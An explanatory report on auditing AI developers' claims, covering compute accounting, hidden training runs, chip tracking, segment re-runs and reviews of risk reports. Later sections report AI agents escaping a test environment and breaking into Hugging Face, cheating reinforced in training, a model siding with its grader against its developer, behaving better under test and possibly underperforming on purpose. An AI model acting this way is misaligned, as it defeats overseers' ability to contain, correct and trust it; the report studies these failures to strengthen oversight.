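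Claims do not all need the same chance of selection. Sampling by weight gave the small reports in the earlier example a 12.5 per cent chance. With a penalty of 50 and a detection chance of 0.5, that is enough to deter lies worth up to about 3, while the 50 per cent chance for medium reports deters lies worth up to 12.5. Sampling by weight works well if a claim's weight roughly matches what a developer could gain by falsifying it. A low-weight claim that is very profitable to falsify needs a higher chance of selection than its weight gives it.

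### MLPerf's audits of speed claims

MLPerf, a family of benchmarks run by the industry consortium MLCommons, comes closer to this approach than most AI schemes. Companies submit results showing how fast their hardware trains or runs AI models. According to Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *MLPerf Inference v0.7 Results* (2020), the October 2020 round, which covered running models, drew more than 1,200 results from 23 organisations and introduced "randomized third party audits for rules compliance".

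It is less clear how much of the selection is random. MLPerf's general submission rules, as of 2024, set a deadline for audit results but do not say how the organisers choose submissions to audit. Once a company has been chosen, *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines* (Jiang, 2022) lets the auditor pick which of the company's benchmarks to rerun "at will, or use random sampling". Neither document gives a probability of selection, so an outsider cannot use the audits to estimate how many results are wrong, or work out how strongly the audits deter false results.

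The auditor connects to the company's machine, confirms that its hardware and software match the submission, reruns the chosen benchmarks and compares the speeds, treating a difference of 2 per cent as material. This takes at least four hours and sometimes several days. To find out whether a system is replaying stored answers, the auditor may ask the company to alter the model slightly. A system that computes its answers should then run at about the same speed but give worse ones. A claim about speed is much easier to test this way than a claim about biological weapons, so the auditor is probably far more likely to detect a false one.

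In addition to audits, MLPerf requires every submitter to review at least one other submission. The organisers rank companies by their number of results and pair them in that order. Competitors can read all the code and have a motive to find faults, so even a company that is not audited faces some scrutiny. AI developers would be much less willing to show rivals their safety tests or training records.

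The penalty may be MLPerf's weak point. Audit results are due in the first week of review, and companies can withdraw their own results until the third week, before publication. The committee's deliberations are confidential. A company caught with a false result could therefore withdraw it and lose little except the gain it had hoped for and its standing with the competitors on the committee. If the penalty F is zero, a false result has a positive expected value unless the company is certain to be caught. A regulator that let developers quietly correct a false compute figure after a random check would create the same incentive.

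## Understated compute and undeclared training runs

The European and American duties begin only above a compute threshold, so a developer that wants to avoid regulation can gain by reporting too little training compute or leaving out a training run. Financial auditors, by contrast, mostly look for figures that are too high, because a company that wants to impress investors overstates its profits.

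Sampling by declared compute makes reports that understate their compute less likely to be checked. Suppose the auditor of the 20 reports weights each one this way, and a large developer declares so little that its report gets a weight of 12.5 instead of 200. With the same sampling interval, the report's chance of selection falls from 1 to 0.125. An undeclared run isn't on the list, so its chance is 0.

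Projecting the error to the full set of reports is also unreliable. If the auditor does select that report and discovers the missing 187.5 points, the error is 15 times the reported weight. Projecting it to an interval of 100 gives 1,500 points, although all 20 reports together declare only 812.5. The estimate is still right on average over many audits, but no single audit would produce a useful figure. The usual upper bound is not valid either, because it assumes that no report is wrong by more than its reported weight.

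An auditor who starts with figures just below a threshold will catch some small understatements. A developer can avoid that attention by reporting a figure far below the threshold. If its true figure is 5 × 10^25, reporting 2 × 10^24 looks less suspicious than reporting 9 × 10^24.

### Two formulas for training compute

An auditor can test a compute figure by calculating it in two ways. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, set out both. One works from the model's architecture:

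training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter, two to produce a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. Training a hypothetical model with 10^11 parameters on 1.4 × 10^13 tokens therefore takes about 8.4 × 10^24 operations.

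The other formula works from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × training time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak of about 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers. If the developer used 8,000 of them for 30 days at 40 per cent utilisation, the total is 8.3 × 10^24 operations, almost the same as the first estimate.

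That agreement depends on the 40 per cent. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method behind a large public database of AI models, gives 30 to 50 per cent as typical for large training runs. At 30 per cent, the same chips would have done 6.2 × 10^24 operations, and at 50 per cent they would have done 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold. The number format matters even more, because chips run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. A developer that trained with 8-bit numbers but used the 16-bit peak speed in the formula would report about half the compute it used.

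The formulas also leave out different things.

| Computing | Architecture formula | Hardware formula |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | Included | Included |
| Extra work on very long texts | Not included | Included |
| Discarded training attempts | Not included | Included only if the developer adds their chip hours |
| Training data generated on the developer's own chips | Not included | Included only if the developer adds the chip hours |
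| Training data generated by another company's model | Not included | Not included |

Processing long texts usually adds little compute. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues report that the simple architecture formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6 per cent less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation. For models that use only part of their network for each token, the developer should count only the active parameters.

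The hardware formula can also overcount compute, because utilisation records cannot separate jobs that share a chip. Erben and colleagues still recommend it as the main method for regulators, since it works for any training technique and reveals fewer trade secrets. They suggest accepting cluster-wide averages instead of a log for every chip, because in a cluster of 100,000 chips something fails about every half hour. This would save developers a lot of paperwork but leave auditors with fewer original records to trace.

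### What belongs in the total

Even with perfect logs, an auditor must know what the developer should have counted before calling a compute figure wrong. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes that developers count almost all the computing they use to develop a model. That includes generating data, training versions they later abandon, and training a "teacher" model whose answers the final model learns to imitate. Under this proposal, developers could leave out open models and data they got free from others, and work that only reduces risks to society.

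Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that its developer said had cost less than $6 million. That figure left out the training of R1, another DeepSeek model from which V3 had partly learned. They warn that a rule allowing such omissions would encourage developers to move their computing into exempt activities. They also criticise the Frontier Model Forum for recommending that developers count only complete training runs and leave out discarded branches.

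The counting rule can determine whether a model exceeds a threshold. Suppose the invented developer spent 8.4 × 10^24 operations on the final run, 2 × 10^24 on discarded attempts and 3 × 10^24 on a teacher model. The model is below the European threshold if only the final run counts, but the broader rule gives a total of 1.34 × 10^25, which is above it.

Erben and colleagues would count all compute that directly changes the model's parameters, but would treat generating training data, which they compare to collecting a dataset, separately. One practical reason is that a developer may generate 100 answers and keep only the best, so two identical training examples can differ a hundredfold in the compute used to make them. The Commission's guidelines do count the compute for privately generated data, so a European auditor would face this difficulty anyway.

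The broad rule is better at preventing evasion, but it has no clear limit because research for one model often helps the next. Casper and colleagues accept that some grey areas will remain. They would require a report that lists each activity and justifies every estimate and exemption. This would help an auditor more than a single total, since the auditor could select individual claims and check the evidence for each.

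They also propose a separate cost threshold, because a developer that buys data from another company's model may not know how many operations went into it but will have an invoice showing the price.

### Comparing a developer's own figures

Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators ask for both estimates and compare them. They report that honest estimates usually agree to within a factor of 2. A difference of more than a factor of 10 would be evidence that the developer had broken the reporting rules. For differences between a factor of 2 and a factor of 10, the regulator would have to ask for a fuller explanation.

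This check is too coarse to enforce a threshold. Twice 8.4 × 10^24 is about 1.7 × 10^25, so two estimates made in good faith for the same model could fall on opposite sides of the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's 30 per cent margin is much narrower than a factor of two.

Comparing a developer's own documents does not detect fraud either, as Erben and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the invented developer really used 32,000 chips and 5.6 × 10^13 tokens, for a total of about 3.4 × 10^25. If it reported only a quarter of the chips and a quarter of the tokens, the two formulas would still agree as closely as before.

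The auditor can make a third estimate from electricity use. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.82 for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other losses, so 8,000 chips would need at most 11 megawatts, or 7.9 gigawatt-hours over 30 days. The 32,000 chips could use almost 32 gigawatt-hours. The developer will find it hard to explain the extra electricity if the bill comes from the power company, but if it supplies the energy figure itself, it can understate that figure as much as it needs to, just as it can the others.

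An auditor can also estimate compute from a model's performance, without the developer's records. Epoch AI fits curves that relate training compute to scores on many tests, using models whose compute is known, and then uses the curves to estimate a new model's compute from its scores. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could use this method for spot checks on models reported to be well below the threshold. The method would mislead regulators if a developer had found a more efficient way to train or had made its model perform badly on purpose.

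Estimates of training compute are rough. Epoch AI gives its most reliable estimates, whatever the method, a 90 per cent range of a factor of 3 in either direction, and its least reliable a factor of 31. Even at a factor of 3, the range for an estimate of 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP runs from 2.8 × 10^24 to 2.5 × 10^25. But an auditor could still use such an estimate to question a developer that reported 2 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that had taken 5 × 10^25.

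### What cloud providers know

Many developers rent their chips from companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which record how many chips each customer uses and for how long for billing. A regulator can use these records to calculate the most computing a customer could have done. If the invented developer rented 8,000 chips for 30 days, it could have done at most 2.1 × 10^25 operations with the chips running at full speed. A 14-day rental would lower the limit to 9.7 × 10^24, so no training run on those chips alone could have crossed the European threshold.

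An upper bound can show that a developer complied, but not that it broke the rules, because the chips may have been serving customers. Erben and colleagues describe other records that would tighten the bound, such as the traffic between chips, which differs between training and other work. They also note that a developer could evade the check if it splits a run among several providers or belongs to the same company as its provider. About 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would need help from other governments. They therefore suggest a voluntary version, in which a developer asks its provider for the records to prove it has complied.

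The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a stricter arrangement, in which developers would notify a government or an international body before training a highly capable model. Cloud providers would confirm the notification before giving the developer access to enough chips for the run. That would make it harder to hide a run on rented hardware, but the cloud providers' check would not cover a developer using its own data centre.

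### Sampling from an independent list

To find unpaid bills missing from a company's books, financial auditors start with delivery records or later payments, rather than the books, and check whether each one was recorded. An auditor of AI developers can do the same by picking entries from records of chip purchases, cloud bills or electricity use and asking the developer to show which declared training run or other job each one belongs to.

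Suppose chip sales and cloud bills show that a developer controlled 20,000 chips for a year, or 240,000 chip-months (all the numbers in this example are invented). The developer says it used 8,000 chip-months for its declared run, 50,000 for experiments and 182,000 for serving customers, but 32,000 of those 182,000 actually went into an undeclared run. At 40 per cent utilisation, the undeclared run took about 3.3 × 10^25 operations, more than three times the European threshold.

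The hidden run used 13 per cent of the chip-months. An auditor who drew 21 chip-months at random and traced each to its job would have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one from the hidden run. If each check had a 50 per cent chance of recognising the hidden run, the auditor would need to draw 44 to have the same chance of detecting it. The chance of selection now depends on how much computing the run used instead of how much the developer reported, so larger hidden runs are easier to find.

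But the independent list has to be complete. Erben and colleagues mention possible sources such as a map of known computing clusters, chip sellers that disclose large sales, and cloud providers that identify their largest customers, as banks do to prevent money laundering. They would reserve satellite images and similar surveillance for developers already suspected of persistent fraud.

A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, required companies to report clusters with a peak above 10^20 operations per second. The 8,000-chip cluster has less than a tenth of that speed, yet at 40 per cent utilisation it would reach the European threshold in 36 days. A cluster just below the cut-off could reach the American threshold of 10^26 operations in about a month. An auditor who checked only the reported clusters could therefore miss training runs that the laws are meant to cover.

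*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a directory that tracks every advanced chip from the factory to its current owner. Shavit considers this feasible because fewer than two dozen factories could make such chips at the time. Each chip would save a fingerprint of the model it held in memory at random moments, about once every ten days. Inspectors would choose chips from the directory at random, confirm that the owner still had them, read the saved fingerprints and look for signs of tampering.

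Auditors can calculate how many inspections they need with the same detection formula they use for samples of claims. A run of 9.9 × 10^24 operations spread over a year would occupy 314 H100 chips at full speed. If the company owns 100,000 chips, about 0.3 per cent of them would have taken part, and most of those would have saved a fingerprint within a month. Shavit calculates how many inspections a year would give a 90 per cent chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end.

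| Size of the run | Company owns 1,000 chips | Company owns 100,000 chips | 10 million chips worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.56 × 10^24 | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10^26 | Too large to train in a year | 60 | 6,020 |

The last column matters if several companies each lend a few chips to a shared run, because an inspector who looked at only one company would find little. Shavit estimates that if chips were faster than the H100, policing training runs of 10^25 FLOP worldwide would take 232,000 inspections a year, which would require about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

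Shavit's scheme has gaps. By 2023, manufacturers had sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features, and governments may be unable to find them all. The scheme also guarantees detection only for training runs at least twice as large as the threshold, because a chip is unlikely to save a fingerprint just after a run crosses the threshold.

### Re-running random segments

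A fingerprint on a chip proves that some training took place. To find out how much, the auditor needs the developer's record of the run and a way to test whether that record is genuine. Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, and small differences in how chips round numbers would make even an honest repetition diverge from it. Short pieces of the run diverge much less, so Shavit proposes checking a random selection of them. This adapts proof-of-learning, which other researchers published in 2021 as a way to prove who had trained a model.

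1. **Record.** The developer saves the state of the model at regular intervals, along with the data it used in between.
2. **Commit.** It sends the auditor a hash of each record, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the record later.
3. **Draw.** Once the developer has committed, the auditor chooses segments at random.
4. **Re-run.** On computers that both sides trust, the auditor starts from the saved state at the beginning of each segment and repeats the training.
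5. **Compare.** The result should match the saved state at the end of the segment, apart from a small tolerance for rounding.

By the usual detection formula, the auditor needs to check 299 segments for a 95 per cent chance of drawing a false one if 1 per cent of the segments are false, and 29 if 10 per cent are. The length of the run hardly affects this number, but it does affect how much computing the checks take. In a run of 8.4 × 10^24 operations divided into 10,000 segments, re-running 300 would take 2.5 × 10^23 operations, about four fifths of the computing that trained GPT-3 in 2020. Shorter segments would take less computing to repeat, but the developer would have to store more saved states, each of which may take up terabytes.

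Assuming that 1 per cent of segments are falsified favours the auditor, but the developer decides how many to falsify. A developer that wants to hide extra training could put all of it between two saved states and record it as one ordinary segment. An auditor who checks 300 of 10,000 segments at random would have a 3 per cent chance of picking that one. Measuring how much the model's parameters changed in every segment would probably reveal the extra training, and it takes far less compute than re-running the segments.

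If a developer may start its record from a half-trained model, it can leave out all the earlier training. Shavit would require every run to start from random numbers that the auditor can reproduce, so that a developer could not present one long run as several short ones. The auditor should also confirm that each segment of a run starts where the previous one ended, and that the last one ends with the model the developer released.

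### From small networks to frontier models

Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues tested the method in *SciCheck* (November 2026). They trained three kinds of small neural network and faked part of some runs by stopping early and filling in the rest of the record. They then re-executed 10 random segments of each run. By the formula, at most 35 per cent of runs with a tenth of their segments faked should pass.

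| Share of the run that was fake | Predicted to pass, at most | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

The 49 per cent came from one kind of network, where 22 of 45 fakes passed. In 21 of these cases, the draw missed the fake segments by chance. In the other, the check included a partly genuine segment, and the tolerance for rounding was loose enough to let it through. This last case is an example of non-sampling risk, which remains even when a computer does the checking.

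Nguyen and colleagues also tried to spot fakes from statistics on each training step, without re-running anything. None of their detectors did much better than chance, because the forger had copied the statistics from genuine training. An auditor who only reads logs would face the same problem.

The checks took less than 1.5 seconds per run, but the largest network had only about 500,000 parameters. The invented model in this section has 200,000 times as many. The researchers did not build the system for committing records in advance, or test forgers who design their records to survive re-running. They also found a weakness in their schedule: if the auditor announces a fixed number of draws gradually during training, the developer knows when the last one has passed and can fake everything after it. Their remedy is to give every segment the same independent chance of being checked, so that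 the developer cannot predict later draws from earlier ones.

Their protocol does not yet require each segment to begin exactly where the previous one ended. *OVIG* (2026) describes a similar scheme that does, because the developer commits to a single ordered series of saved states.

Re-running segments cannot reveal a separate run that the developer never recorded. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes combining re-runs with power meters and other sensors in data centres. The auditor would confirm a sample of the declared work, then check that the declared total matches the amount of computing implied by the sensors. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya) instead proposes attaching simple devices to a data centre's network cables to hash all the traffic. The auditor could later demand any random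 part of the original traffic and have it re-run. Cankaya argues that a developer cheating in secret has to avoid detection every time, because the auditor needs to succeed only once. But a mismatch may also come from a faulty chip, and the threat of being caught is a much weaker deterrent if developers can always blame the equipment.

Cankaya's system is a design on paper, and he invites engineers to find its mistakes. Baker and colleagues write that many of the technologies they describe still have to be built or tested against determined attackers. They list trusted computing clusters, suitable sensors and tests for forged training data among the missing parts. The estimates that UN Scientific Advisory Board members heard for building verification into chips ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to totally impossible.

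People who know about a hidden run can report it, which requires no new hardware. EU whistleblower law already covers breaches of the AI Act, and Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators consider whether employees of developers and cloud providers need more protection. A run that occupies thousands of chips for a month is hard to hide from the engineers who schedule those chips, but Baker and colleagues caution that whether anyone reports it depends on how many people know and how loyal they are.

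## Error rates found when claims are checked

Nobody appears to have published a sound estimate of what share of AI developers' claims are false. Researchers have counted claims that outsiders cannot verify and information that developers have not published, and reviewers have found mistakes in individual reports, but none of these results is an error rate. The examples in the table are invented.

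| Finding | What the checker has shown | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False | The claim differs from the facts | A developer reports 8 × 10^25 operations but used 1.1 × 10^26 |
| Misleading | The claim is accurate, but a reasonable reader would draw the wrong conclusion | A 98 per cent refusal rate covers only single requests in English |
| Unverifiable | Outsiders lack what they need to confirm or refute the claim | A developer publishes a test score but not the prompts |
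| Undisclosed | The developer has not published the information | A developer releases a model without a safety report |

An unverifiable claim may still be true, and checking every number in a claim may not reveal that it is misleading. *Validating Claims About AI*, Stanford HAI's guide for policymakers, recommends asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two, and the last of these questions is the one that exposes misleading claims.

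Auditors have no claim to select when a company does not disclose information. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, citing a delayed safety report (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

### How many claims outsiders can verify

In *From Claim to Check* (2026), Chaudhury examined whether an outsider could validate each of 61 claims, drawn from 16 public documents by 12 model developers, using only the information released with it. Chaudhury scored the claims on a six-field reproducibility rubric and judged 13 of them (21 per cent) directly verifiable. The others failed mainly because their wording was ambiguous, the developer had not fully described the test procedure, or outsiders could not access the test environment.

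Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept, and the abstract gives no rule for choosing the claims. Even if the 61 claims were a random sample, the 95 per cent interval around 21 per cent would run from roughly 13 to 33 per cent. Claims from the same document also tend to share faults, such as a missing description of the test. If the correlation between such claims were 0.3 (an invented figure), the 61 would carry about as much information as 33 independent claims, and the interval would widen to roughly 11 to 38 per cent.

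If all 13 verifiable claims are true, anywhere from zero to 79 per cent of the 61 claims could still be false, so these figures are not evidence that 79 per cent are false.

A larger study gives a somewhat better picture of the documentation. Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* rated 412 claims on a three-point scale, using 68 model cards from Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and 24 reports from HELM, a benchmark project. It rated 38.1 per cent of the claims well supported, 20.1 per cent unsubstantiated and about 42 per cent in between. Safety claims did worse, with 26.3 per cent well supported and 28.1 per cent unsubstantiated.

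Mahule's interval for the 38.1 per cent runs from 33.5 to 42.8 per cent, about what 412 independent claims would give. The claims came from only 92 documents, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. The result doesn't contradict Chaudhury's 21 per cent, because a claim can be well supported without giving enough detail for someone else to repeat the test.

The weak showing of safety claims fits the argument by Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) that the most consequential safety claims are often the least reproducible, which they call an "evidential inversion". This is a problem for an auditor who selects claims by importance and works only from public documents. If the auditor draws 30 claims and about a fifth can be verified, as in Chaudhury's set, only six checks would give a verdict. Even if all six claims were true, the auditor could rule out only an error rate above 39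 per cent, and only for the kind of claim that outsiders can verify.

Missing information is easier to count than errors. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) used a program to search for public documentation of 50 models, then scored its completeness by a vote of three language models. Safety topics had the largest gaps. Out of 200 possible points per topic (4 for each model), the models lost 148 for deception by the model, 124 for hallucinations (confident false answers) and 116 for child safety. A low score could also mean that the search missed a document.

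*Audit Cards* (2025) reports that most evaluation reports omit the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model. Readers who don't know how much access the auditors had can't tell whether a clean result means there were no problems or the check was too shallow to find them.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

The verdict on one prominent claim depends heavily on which of the four findings a checker is looking for. OpenAI wrote in its September 2026 launch post for GPT-6 Astra that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to work out without instructions. A benchmark is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them.

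ARC Prize, the foundation that built the ARC-AGI-3 test, ran Astra with two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that controls what it can do and what it remembers between requests. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for both harnesses at six settings for how much the model reasons.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
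| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and only the notes the model selects carry forward. The Provider Adapter uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

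OpenAI reports the highest score across effort settings. The six Provider Adapter scores average 98.3 per cent, so picking the highest added only 1.6 points, compared with 37 points from the choice of harness.

The 99.9 per cent figure is true, and ARC Prize obtained it too. OpenAI disclosed the harness in a footnote, saying that it changed two settings to "better match real-world performance". The word "saturates" is harder to defend, because Astra fell more than a third short of a perfect score with the Standard harness.

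The comparison with OpenAI's previous model is the most misleading part. The launch post compares Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, but only Sol's score came from the Standard harness, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on that harness. The Next Web acknowledges that its launch coverage repeated the same comparison.

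OpenAI knew how much these settings mattered. Five weeks before the launch, it had published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), about Sol. If the same tripling applied to Sol's 7.8 per cent, Sol would have scored about 23 per cent with the settings used for Astra. Astra would still be far ahead, so the error affects only the size of the improvement.

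OpenAI's choice is defensible because any developer who pays for the model can use the same features, so a customer may care more about 99.9 than about 62.7. ARC Prize treats the two harnesses as measuring different things and now publishes results from both, clearly labelled. But someone comparing companies, or judging how fast models are improving, needs the Standard score. An auditor who only reran the test with OpenAI's settings would have confirmed the claim without noticing that the score was unsuitable for those purposes.

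### Scores that changed after publication

An auditor also has to decide which version of a claim to check. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, found that OpenAI had changed several results in its launch post after publication. The Next Web, citing her comparison of archived copies, counts five. Astra's reported hallucination rate went from 4.2 per cent to 2 per cent and back to 4.2. The reported mathematics score of a competing model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, fell from 87.8 to 78 per cent, then rose to 83. Sol's reported score on a hacking test rose from 5.5 to 11.5 per cent, a result that used a reasoning setting OpenAI does not sell.

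OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the version of the model, the surrounding software and the run. That could explain a drop from 4.2 to 2 per cent on a test of 100 questions, which would be about two fewer wrong answers. On a test of 5,000 questions, the same drop would be 110 fewer wrong answers, far too many to put down to chance. Outsiders cannot tell which case applies because the system card doesn't give the number of questions, as Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy found.

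Two of Anthropic's scores on a health test went up, so not every change favoured OpenAI. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI told Forlini that scores often change in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies state what they changed whenever they revise a published figure. Until they do, an auditor should save a dated copy of every document before drawing a sample, because otherwise a developer can correct a selected claim before anyone checks it.

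Readers can test some broad claims against the developer's own numbers. OpenAI's launch post calls Astra "the best model for software engineering to date", but its table of six coding tests puts Astra first on only three. Astra trails by less than half a point on two of the others and by about one point on the third. The noise OpenAI described could easily account for these gaps, so the table neither confirms nor refutes the claim.

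### Outside reviews of risk reports

Reviewers with access to internal evidence have found errors that readers of the published documents could not detect. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a chapter of an Anthropic risk report. The chapter argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development, and relied partly on a survey about how people used the model.

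METR found one clear misstatement: Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". It also objected that the sample was small, the questions were coarse and the argument left out the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR judged the chapter's evidence inadequate but accepted the chapter's conclusion, because METR's own tests and the model's record since release supported it.

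Someone compiling error rates could therefore justify recording this chapter as false because of the survey count, unsupported because of the argument, or correct because of the conclusion. A useful audit report would give all three results and separate the trivial miscount from the weak argument.

METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* had a similarly mixed result. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misbehaviour by the same model, Opus 4.6, was "very low but not negligible", but considered several of the supporting claims weak. It noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed, and worried that the model might behave better when it recognises a test. In both reviews, METR drew some of its confidence from the model's public use without serious trouble, which is evidence that does not yet exist when a company decides whether to release a model.

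Companies often correct their reports during a review. METR (2025) describes several rounds of revision to an earlier Anthropic report and to METR's own review of it. For both 2026 reports, METR published separate reviews of the original and the revised version, and recommends reading the first. An error rate calculated only from final versions would leave out the mistakes reviewers had caught.

These reviews also cover only companies that agreed to them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a wider assessment, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which gave METR more access and editorial independence than before. Developers that refuse such reviews may make more errors or different kinds of errors.

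Some checks produce no public result. In 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in a sealed computing environment that both had approved. Google could not see the test questions, and AVERI could not see the model's parameters. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI gave its findings to Google in confidence, and that the partners published the method but no score. The trial showed that such a test is possible, but it did not add to public knowledge of how often Google's claims are right.

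### Errors that came to light through incidents

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Checking documents beforehand would probably not have revealed that the environment couldn't contain them, because a sound network plan would support the claim of isolation even if the system had an opening that nobody knew about.

To find an error in a claim of isolation before an incident, an auditor has to try to break out of the environment. The attempt may still miss the error, because the people making it may be less capable or less persistent than the model. An isolation claim that passed a test with last year's model needs a new test when a stronger model arrives.

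The agents' behaviour in training was also hard to see. According to MINT Research, OpenAI reported after the incident that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model responsible, and that training had then reinforced the cheating. OpenAI found this by rechecking the model's written reasoning with monitors it had improved using hindsight from the investigation, so before the incident its staff could have sincerely reported less cheating than there was.

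Anthropic checks its training environments for problems. For one model, Claude Mythos Preview, it reported that it had not measured how well these checks work and that they had not caught some faulty environments until after they were used in training.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that outsiders should examine training runs as well as finished models, because bad behaviour may appear midway and then disappear from view before the final tests. Apollo tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one scenario, a late version sided with the grader against the developer's preferences 87 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for an earlier one.

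The outside inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in was narrow. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, with seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. According to MINT Research, the agreed scope also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training. OpenAI's account of how it arose therefore still rests mainly on the company's own evidence.

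Incidents prove that some claims were false, but we can't calculate an error rate from them because nobody has published how many testing environments developers believed were isolated, or how many others had openings that no model tried to use.

### How access changes what auditors detect

Goyal and colleagues measured how much auditors gain from deeper access to a model, more queries and more computing power. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied the three resources separately.

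In one task, a dishonest developer answered the auditor's question with the model's output for a different input. The researchers measured detection by AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An auditor that saw only the model's final yes-or-no answers scored 0.5 no matter how many questions it asked. Seeing the raw score behind each answer and the model's internal calculations raised the average to about 0.69.

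In another task, the auditor had to recognise lies by four large language models. The last column of the table is a calculation that Goyal and colleagues did not make. It assumes that the auditor's scores for lies and for honest replies follow bell curves of equal width, and that the auditor wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest replies as lies.

| What the auditor had | AUROC | Share of lies caught |
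|---|---|---|
| Text of replies, 3,000 examples | 0.90 | 57% |
| One internal layer, 100 examples | 0.92 | 63% |
| One internal layer, 3,000 examples | 0.98 | 90% |
| Full access and most data | 0.99 | 95% |
| The same, but with new types of lie | 0.67 | 15% |

A little internal access helped more than a thirtyfold increase in the number of examples, but access beyond the first layer added almost nothing. The last row is the most worrying for auditors, because a model or company can deceive them in a way they have not practised detecting.

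The same set of replies can produce very different error rates, depending on how well the auditor detects lies. Suppose 10 of 100 replies are lies. An auditor with an AUROC of 0.99 would flag about 14 replies, most of them lies. An auditor with an AUROC of 0.67 would flag about 6, of which only one or two would be lies. A reader who compared the two totals might conclude that the second set of replies was more honest, even though both contain 10 lies.

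When the task was to estimate how differently a model treated two groups, asking more questions reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 in most conditions, while internal access reduced it by 0.01 to 0.03. The same pattern probably applies to checking a refusal rate, which is also an average of visible answers. Goyal and colleagues ran two of their three tasks on small artificial models, so their figures can help auditors decide which resource to ask for first but do not predict the results of frontier audits.

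Access to the model hardly helps auditors check some claims. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that questioning a model can't reveal whether people consented to the use of their data, or whether a company paid its data workers what it reported. To check such claims, an auditor needs contracts and payment records, or a complaint from someone with first-hand knowledge.

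### Error rates in pollution, carbon and platform audits

Who pays the auditor can matter as much as what the auditor sees. AVERI took no payment for the Gemini test, and its director, Miles Brundage, has suggested a rule under which companies "can pay but not select" their auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, reports a test of a similar arrangement in Gujarat. This experiment was separate from their work on inspections.

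Factories in Gujarat normally chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. For a randomly chosen group of plants, researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some measurements. Auditors in this group were 80 per cent less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not, and the plants later polluted less.

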